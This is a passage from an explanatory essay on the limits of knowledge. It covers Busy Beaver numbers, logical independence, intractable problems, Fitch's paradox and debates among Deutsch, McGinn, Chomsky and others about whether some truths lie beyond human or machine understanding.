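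About 16.7 trillion five-state machines are possible. The contributors cut the number to examine to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches. They then wrote programs called deciders, each able to show that certain kinds of machine run forever. A typical decider finds a set of situations that the machine can never leave and in which it never stops. None of the deciders worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop.

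In spring 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys finished proving the whole result in Coq, a program that checks proofs line by line. Experts had been too pessimistic about such problems. In 1963 Radó called the situation for the fourth number "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady proved its value twenty years later, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth Busy Beaver number, S(6), and they have better reasons. S(6) is enormously larger than the fifth number. Its known lower bound is written using tetration, which means building a tower of exponents. For example, 2 tetrated to 4 is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536, and 2 tetrated to 5 has 19,729 digits. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* reports that S(6) is greater than 2 tetrated to the 2 tetrated to the 2 tetrated to the 9. This is a tower of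 2s whose height is a tower of 2s, whose height is a tower of nine 2s. As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 six-state machines, not counting equivalent ones, that nobody had shown either to stop or to run forever.

Whether one of these machines, Antihydra, ever stops depends on a simple question about whole numbers. The sequence starts with 8, and each number is multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down to get the next, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops if the count of odd numbers so far is ever more than twice the count of even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will almost certainly never happen. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but their estimate is based on treating the numbers as random. A proof seems very difficult because the question resembles the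 Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for decades.

AI systems now help with this work. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas, or intermediate results, in the Coq proof of the fourth number. No program can settle the machines of every size, though better programs may settle many more of the remaining ones.

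### Machines that set theory cannot settle

The standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove whether some larger machines ever stop. Most mathematicians regard Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, as a sufficient foundation for nearly everything they do. One can design a machine that lists every proof in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency.

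ZF also can't prove the value of the Busy Beaver number S(n) for a machine of that size. If it could, it could also prove that the machine was still running after S(n) steps and would therefore run forever.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour set theory can't settle, which had 7,910 states. That machine relied on a result for which Harvey Friedman had not published a proof, but later machines avoid this. By August 2025 the smallest known machine had 432 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records four improvements between 11 and 21 October 2026, two of them made with help from ChatGPT, that reduced the number to 215. So ZF can prove the value of S(5) but not of S(215), and nobody knows where between them it first fails. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that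 it already fails at 20, and after the new bound on S(6) he wondered whether it might fail at 7, 8 or 9.

None of this proves that the 215-state machine is beyond human understanding. Anyone who is confident that ZF is consistent can be equally confident that the machine never stops. A stronger system can prove that the machine never stops, though people then have to trust that system.

If the idealised human mind is equivalent to a machine, however, there must be a last Busy Beaver number that it can find. Otherwise a program could calculate S(n) for every n by listing everything the mind could prove until it came to the answer. Once the mind fails at one number, it must fail at every later one, because anyone who knew S(100) could find S(99) by running all the 99-state machines for S(100) steps. Nobody knows which number would be the last, but it is at least the fifth.

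### Unsolvable and intractable problems

Most of the problems that people can't solve in practice are solvable in principle. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route that visits a set of cities and returns home. A program could solve any case by checking every tour. But with n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 tours, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten cities give 181,440 tours. Sixty cities give about 7 × 10⁷⁹, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ tours per second would need about 2 × 10⁵⁴ years to check them all.

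Yet mathematicians have solved far larger cases exactly. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Their method first finds a good tour, then solves an easier version of the problem that leaves out some of the rules for a valid tour. The best answer to the easier version can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so it gives a lower limit on the length. The method raises this limit by adding rules back and splitting the problem into cases, until it proves that no tour can be shorter than the best one found. This rules out huge numbers of tours at once, without checking them individually.

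The number of possible tours is therefore a poor guide to how hard a particular case is. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no method solves every case quickly, but many real cases have a structure that a clever method can use. Some other problems are provably intractable. When the rules of chess are extended to larger boards, the time needed to find perfect moves must grow exponentially as the board grows.

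People run into intractable problems, which take too long to solve exactly, long before they run into the halting problem. Such problems would limit them even if their minds were not machines, because they would still have too little time to check every case. People settle for answers that are good enough, as when a delivery driver picks a route that gets the parcels delivered by evening, even if it isn't the shortest. A machine could equal people without solving such problems exactly.

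### Fitch's paradox

Another argument for limits on knowledge uses nothing but logic and applies to every kind of mind. The American logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, and it came from an anonymous referee whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church. It starts from the principle that every truth is knowable, meaning that for each truth it is at least possible for somebody to know it at some time. It concludes that somebody at some time actually does know every truth:

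1. Suppose there is a truth that nobody ever knows. For example, suppose that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, and that nobody ever finds this out.
2. Then the following statement is true: "Caesar had an even number of hairs, and nobody ever knows that he did."
3. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know this whole statement.
4. That person would know its first half, that the number was even.
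5. The person would also know its second half, and nobody can know something false. So nobody would ever know that the number was even, which contradicts step 4.

Nobody could know the statement in step 2, so if every truth is knowable, there can't be a truth that nobody ever knows. But such truths obviously exist, including some about Caesar's hair, so most philosophers conclude that some truths are unknowable.

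Philosophers have tried several ways to keep some form of the principle. Williamson pointed out that the last step depends on classical logic. Intuitionistic logic does not allow one to infer a statement merely from the falsity of its denial, so in that logic the argument shows only that there is no truth that nobody ever knows. It doesn't follow that somebody knows each truth. This is still uncomfortable, because nobody could then consistently say that the fact about Caesar's hair will never be known. Neil Tennant restricts the principle to truths that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes the statement in step 2. Critics call this restriction arbitrary, since it seems to have no purpose except to block the proof. Dorothy Edgington suggests that someone in a different possible situation could know that something is true but unknown in ours. It is hard to explain how that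 person could single out our situation to think about it.

The paradox matters less for human problem-solving than it first appears to. The statement about Caesar is unknowable only because learning its first half would make its second half false. Somebody could have counted the hairs and learned whether the number was even. So the proof shows that some truths are unknowable, but it doesn't identify any question that people could not have answered.

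## Whether some problems lie beyond human understanding

The limits that Turing and Gödel discovered apply to every computable mind, so they are no reason to think humans are worse off than other thinkers. But the human brain may have limits of its own. Nobody can teach a dog what a prime number is, and there may likewise be truths that people could never grasp but a differently built mind would find easy.

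### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no truths lie beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. Suppose no law forbade a certain change, but nobody could bring it about, however much they knew. The change would never happen, and Deutsch says a regularity without exceptions is itself a law of nature, so a law would forbid the change after all.

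This argument doesn't show that people can acquire the knowledge. Curing a disease might require a theory that no human could understand. Deutsch therefore also claims that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong post, he says the same of any AI. One way to reconstruct his case is this:

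1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that a physical system can.
2. Every mind is a physical system, and its thinking is computation.
3. A person with enough paper, or with a computer, can therefore carry out the computation by which any other mind understands something.
4. If a person can carry out that computation, the person can also come to understand what the other mind understands.

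Conclusion: people can understand whatever any mind can. Minds differ only in speed and memory, which tools can extend.

The first two steps rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis and the assumption that thinking is computation. The third is the pen-and-paper argument. The fourth, the inference that people can understand any explanation because they can carry out any computation, is the most doubtful.

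Suppose a woman simulates an alien scientist's brain with pencil and paper. If she makes no mistakes, she will eventually write down the alien's correct answer. But like the man in the Chinese room, she may have no idea what the answer is about.

If the alien's problem was to find a number, the woman has solved it, just as a clerk who fills in a tax form line by line has found out how much tax is due even if he doesn't know why any line is there. But she hasn't solved it if the problem was to understand something. Someone who understands a method can usually spot a misprint in the instructions, adapt the method to a new case and work out a forgotten step, and she can do none of these. The LessWrong post makes the same point about its author as a small child, who could have learned to carry out any computation but would not have known why he was doing it.

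Deutsch can accept this, because he doesn't think following instructions amounts to explaining. A laptop is a universal computer apart from its limited memory, yet he would say it explains nothing. A LessWrong commenter who defends him, alanf, denies that Deutsch's claims about explanation are about Turing-completeness. In Deutsch's view, people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He therefore needs a reason besides computational universality to think this process can produce every explanation.

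One reason he gives is that systems built for a limited purpose can suddenly become universal. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number. Human thinking may have made a similar jump. But we can prove that the digits cover every whole number only because the whole numbers are precisely defined, and nobody has a comparable definition of all possible explanations with which to prove the same of human thinking.

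Deutsch argues that believing in things only superior minds could understand is like believing in the supernatural. The comparison is unfair to anyone who thinks that these things obey ordinary natural laws and that some other mind could explain them. He is right that such a belief can become an excuse to stop looking for explanations, but the belief could still be true.

A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a point like LeCun's, that people can't think of the things they can't think of, so failing to imagine an exception to Deutsch's claim doesn't establish it. *Universal explainers*, from DYEL's podcast glossary, attributes to Deutsch the weaker claim that any person could understand whatever any other person can. Even if that is true, all humans might share the same limit on what they can understand.

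alanf replies that if people learn to write general AI programs, they will be able to simulate them, and only memory and speed will be left to worry about. But developers can train a system without understanding how it works. They could then run a mind whose explanations they couldn't follow.

### McGinn on consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that people have already met a problem they can't solve. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real and not miraculous.

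McGinn thinks a mind can notice a problem whose answer it cannot understand. He imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. The creature might observe that the pressure of a sealed gas rises with its temperature, and wonder why. It could never explain this ordinary fact, because the explanation involves molecules, which it has never perceived and so cannot conceive of.

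He believes that people are in the same position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain how the brain produces experience, but he argues that we cannot form a concept of it. Through introspection we are aware of our experiences, but not of how they depend on the brain. When we look at the brain, we see only things laid out in space, and he cannot imagine how any spatial property would explain an experience.

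That leaves inference from what we observe, which is how scientists arrived at molecules. McGinn replies that people formed the concept of a molecule by imagining smaller versions of objects they could see, and that smaller versions of things in the brain would explain consciousness no better than the things themselves. More generally, he says, physical observations of the brain require only physical explanations. We don't need to mention consciousness to explain them, so we don't need P either.

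This last argument is the weakest, because investigators can use what people report and what they themselves experience as well as physical observations. They can then look for a theory that explains how brain states and experiences go together. McGinn accepts that the two are correlated and that the correlation has an explanation. He gives good reasons to think that neither introspection alone nor brain scans alone will reveal P, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody could find it by using both.

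McGinn has another argument, based on bat echolocation. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experiences. McGinn thinks that understanding the theory would require knowing what those experiences are like, and humans cannot know this. But a theory might explain why bats have the experiences they do without enabling a reader to imagine them. McGinn also concedes that his argument, even if right, leaves open the possibility of explaining human consciousness.

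McGinn doesn't think greater intelligence would help. He thinks our descendants will fail too, however large their frontal lobes become, if they still form their concepts of the brain and the mind through perception and introspection. Jerry Fodor, in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, writes that people may be "smart in the wrong way". McGinn accepts that a mind that thought about brains as abstractly as we think about numbers might find the problem easy, but he would not be surprised if no possible mind could solve it.

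In 1993 McGinn proposed a more general reason for the failure. He suggested that people understand things by identifying simple elements and the laws by which they combine, as linguists do with words and grammar. He thinks consciousness is not made of parts in this way. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) objects that economics, epidemiology and climate science don't seem to fit the pattern. Climate science is a poor counterexample, since climate models calculate how neighbouring regions of air and water affect one another. Vlerick's better objection is that new tools can change how people reason, and nobody can list the tools that people will invent.

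### Chomsky's mysteries and Fodor's argument

Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. How parents pass traits to their offspring was a problem in this sense even before anyone knew about DNA.

Chomsky's standard example of a mystery is a prime-number maze for rats. *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post about an interview with him, describes a maze in which the rat must turn right at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Rats can learn very complicated mazes, but Chomsky says they cannot learn this one because they have no concept of a prime. He infers that people must have similar limits, since the human brain is also a biological organ. He attributes science to an innate "science-forming faculty" that makes some theories accessible to people and leaves others out of reach. He thinks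 children similarly have an innate grammar that suits them to learn some possible languages and not others.

The rats show that some things can be beyond a brain's understanding, but they are weaker evidence that anything is beyond ours. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and people like universal computers. An adding machine can only add, but it doesn't follow that a computer, which is also a machine made of parts, must be as narrowly limited. The comparison shows that we can't infer human limits directly from those of rats, though it doesn't prove that people are universal in the relevant sense.

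Chomsky also uses the example of Newton's theory of gravity, in which the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space with nothing to transmit the force. Newton himself thought this absurd. The title of Chomsky's *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) comes from Hume's remark that Newton had revealed some of nature's secrets while showing that others would stay hidden. In an article on chomsky.info, Chomsky describes the conclusion that some features of the material world are "inconceivable to us" but real. On his account, scientists stopped trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it.

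The example of gravity supports Chomsky less than it seems to, because Einstein later replaced Newton's action at a distance with a theory in which gravity spreads through space at the speed of light. Chomsky can reply that curved space-time is no easier to imagine than a pull across empty space. But then the mystery he describes is a limit on what people can imagine, and they can still have very good theories of gravity despite that limit.

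Fodor's argument, from *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), is more general and does not depend on evolution. A brick has no beliefs because it lacks the right internal structure. Anything that does have beliefs must have some structure, and Fodor cannot see how that structure could fail to limit what it can believe. Vlerick sets out the argument in steps:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. Minds with a built-in structure are limited in what they can think.
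3. Minds that are limited in what they can think are closed to some significant truths about the world.

Conclusion: human minds are closed to some significant truths about the world.

Vlerick accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. He imagines one creature that locates points in space by coordinates, and another that divides space into boxes within boxes. Perhaps neither can think in the other's way, yet both can locate any point as precisely as they like. Similarly, a bat and a frog can find the same fly by different senses. So a mind can lack some ways of representing the world without missing any part of it. This refutes the general inference, but some truths may still require a way of thinking that humans lack.

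A universal computer is another counterexample to the idea that a fixed structure must put a mind at a disadvantage. Its basic rules never change, yet it can run any program. It can't solve the halting problem, but no other computer can either. Fodor may therefore be right that every mind has limits, even if Deutsch is right that no mind could understand what people cannot.

Fodor also based his conclusion on his belief that people are born with all their basic concepts, even "proton", and can only recombine them. These innate concepts might not include the ones that a true science needs. Vlerick discusses a reply by Matthew Rellihan, who argues that people can acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. Someone who has no idea what acidity is can still identify acids with litmus paper, and a colour-blind man can learn which things are red by asking his wife. Vlerick doubts that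 the man acquires the concept of red this way, but agrees that he gains access to a property he could not detect by himself.

Concepts may not be the only limit. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits of syntax, implementation and abduction (the ability to come up with explanations). A mind might have every concept a theory uses and still never think of the theory.

### Language and other tools

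Daniel Dennett objected that comparisons with animals leave out language. Monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't ask what an electron is. To support McGinn, one would need an animal that understands a question but can never understand the answer, and nobody has found one. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett also used Chomsky's linguistics to argue against him. If people can in principle understand all of the infinitely many sentences their grammar allows, they should be able to understand the sentences that state the solution to a mystery. In a 2017 passage that Boudry and colleagues quote, he added that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has already begun to investigate it.

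Being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee an answer, however. Anyone who can multiply and count can understand what it would take for the Antihydra machine to stop, but perhaps nobody will ever prove whether it does. A solution might also require concepts that people can't form. People can recognise a sentence as grammatical without understanding it, as with Chomsky's example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Dennett's reply still weakens the analogy with rats, because language allows people to define new concepts in terms of old ones and to correct each other's mistakes.

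Boudry and colleagues say much the same about tools in general. Instruments detect what the senses can't, writing extends memory, and mathematics and computers make it possible to model the climate. People also think together. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists as a group do. Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that it is a mistake to look for human limits in a single brain without tools. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no combination of people and tools, including tools not yet invented, could ever bring us closer to solving it.

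They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago, a story Boudry had used earlier in The Conversation's *Human intelligence*. The visitors note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and predict that they will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. The prediction was wrong, even though our brains have hardly changed since then.

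The story is good evidence against the view that people can understand only what was useful to their ancestors. It is weaker evidence that people can understand everything, because any truths beyond our understanding would never appear among the mysteries we have solved, however many we solve.

The answer also depends on what counts as a tool. A telescope gives an astronomer evidence that they still have to interpret. A machine that interprets the evidence and reports a conclusion may leave the astronomer understanding no more than before. If new brain parts also count as tools, a monkey with enough of them might understand electrons, and the claim that humans can understand everything would no longer be specific to human minds.

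Boudry and colleagues expect that if science reaches a limit, it will be more like a swamp than a wall, with each advance requiring more resources than the last. This seems likely, given how many researchers and how much equipment discoveries like the Higgs boson now require. But progress may eventually become so difficult that it stops, so the difference from closure could be small in practice.

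### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

Much of the appeal of McGinn's case comes from how bewildering consciousness is. Boudry and colleagues argue that he confuses being unable to form an accurate theory of something with having the theory but being unable to find it intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry had already drawn this distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017).

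Quantum mechanics is the best example of a theory that people have worked out but don't find intuitive. It assigns each possible outcome of an experiment a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of that outcome. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of 1/2. If an experimenter blocks one route, the particle reaches the detector with probability (1/2)², or 1/4. If both routes are open, the amplitudes add. They total 1, so the particle always reaches the detector. But lengthening one route slightly can make its amplitude negative, and then the total is 0 and the particle never arrives. The arithmetic is simple and experiments confirm it, yet it is very hard to picture how opening a second route could stop light from arriving.

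Boudry and colleagues point out that intuition can improve even in quantum mechanics, which the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands. Students begin with comparisons to waves and to planets orbiting the Sun, and discard the ones that mislead them. An experienced physicist can often sense that an answer is wrong before doing the calculation. People once found it just as hard to believe that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

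Boudry and colleagues use this example to pose a dilemma for believers in cognitive closure. If people count as closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with an extremely accurate theory, and people might have an equally good theory of consciousness. If they don't, bewilderment is poor evidence of closure. McGinn would probably choose the second option, since he suggests that people may be just able to understand the stranger parts of quantum theory. He would then have to rely on his arguments about how people form concepts.

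The division into two kinds of failure omits cases where a theory predicts something without explaining it. Physicists agree almost completely on what quantum mechanics predicts but disagree about what is happening while light travels. Deutsch believes that the theory describes many parallel universes and that people already have the explanation. Others think it is only a method of prediction. If they are right, and no better account is available to us, the quantum world would be partly a mystery despite the theory's success. A theory of consciousness might likewise correctly predict which brain states go with which experiences without explaining why.

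### What each view implies for machines

If Deutsch is right, any strong AI would have the same kind of mind as ours. It might think faster and remember more, but people would be capable of understanding any explanation it had. They might still be unable to keep up with it. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do in an hour what took the person 114 years. Deutsch expects people to make up such differences with better tools. Until they did, there could be explanations that no one alive was able to follow, even though the human mind was capable of understanding them in principle.

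A machine could still understand a problem that is cognitively closed to humans, as long as some possible mind can. On McGinn's account, a faster or larger version of a human mind would not be enough, because it would form concepts in the same way, so an emulation of a human brain would be as baffled by consciousness as we are. A machine trained on human writing might inherit many of our concepts and some of our limits with them, but it might not reason as people do.

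Cognitive closure would not stop people from building strong AI. If human intelligence were a mystery in Chomsky's sense, people could not design a machine from a full theory of how minds work, but they might still copy a brain or find a successful design by trial and error, as evolution did. McGinn's mystery about consciousness would not affect whether strong AI is possible, since the term as used here requires only ability. It would still matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know whether the machine was conscious.

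A machine could also provide evidence about which view is right. Suppose one produced a theory of consciousness whose predictions were always correct, and then tried to teach it to people. If students made steady progress, even over several generations, that would support Deutsch and Boudry and colleagues. If none made any progress, while machines of quite different designs learned the theory easily from one another, the best explanation might be that human minds cannot understand it.
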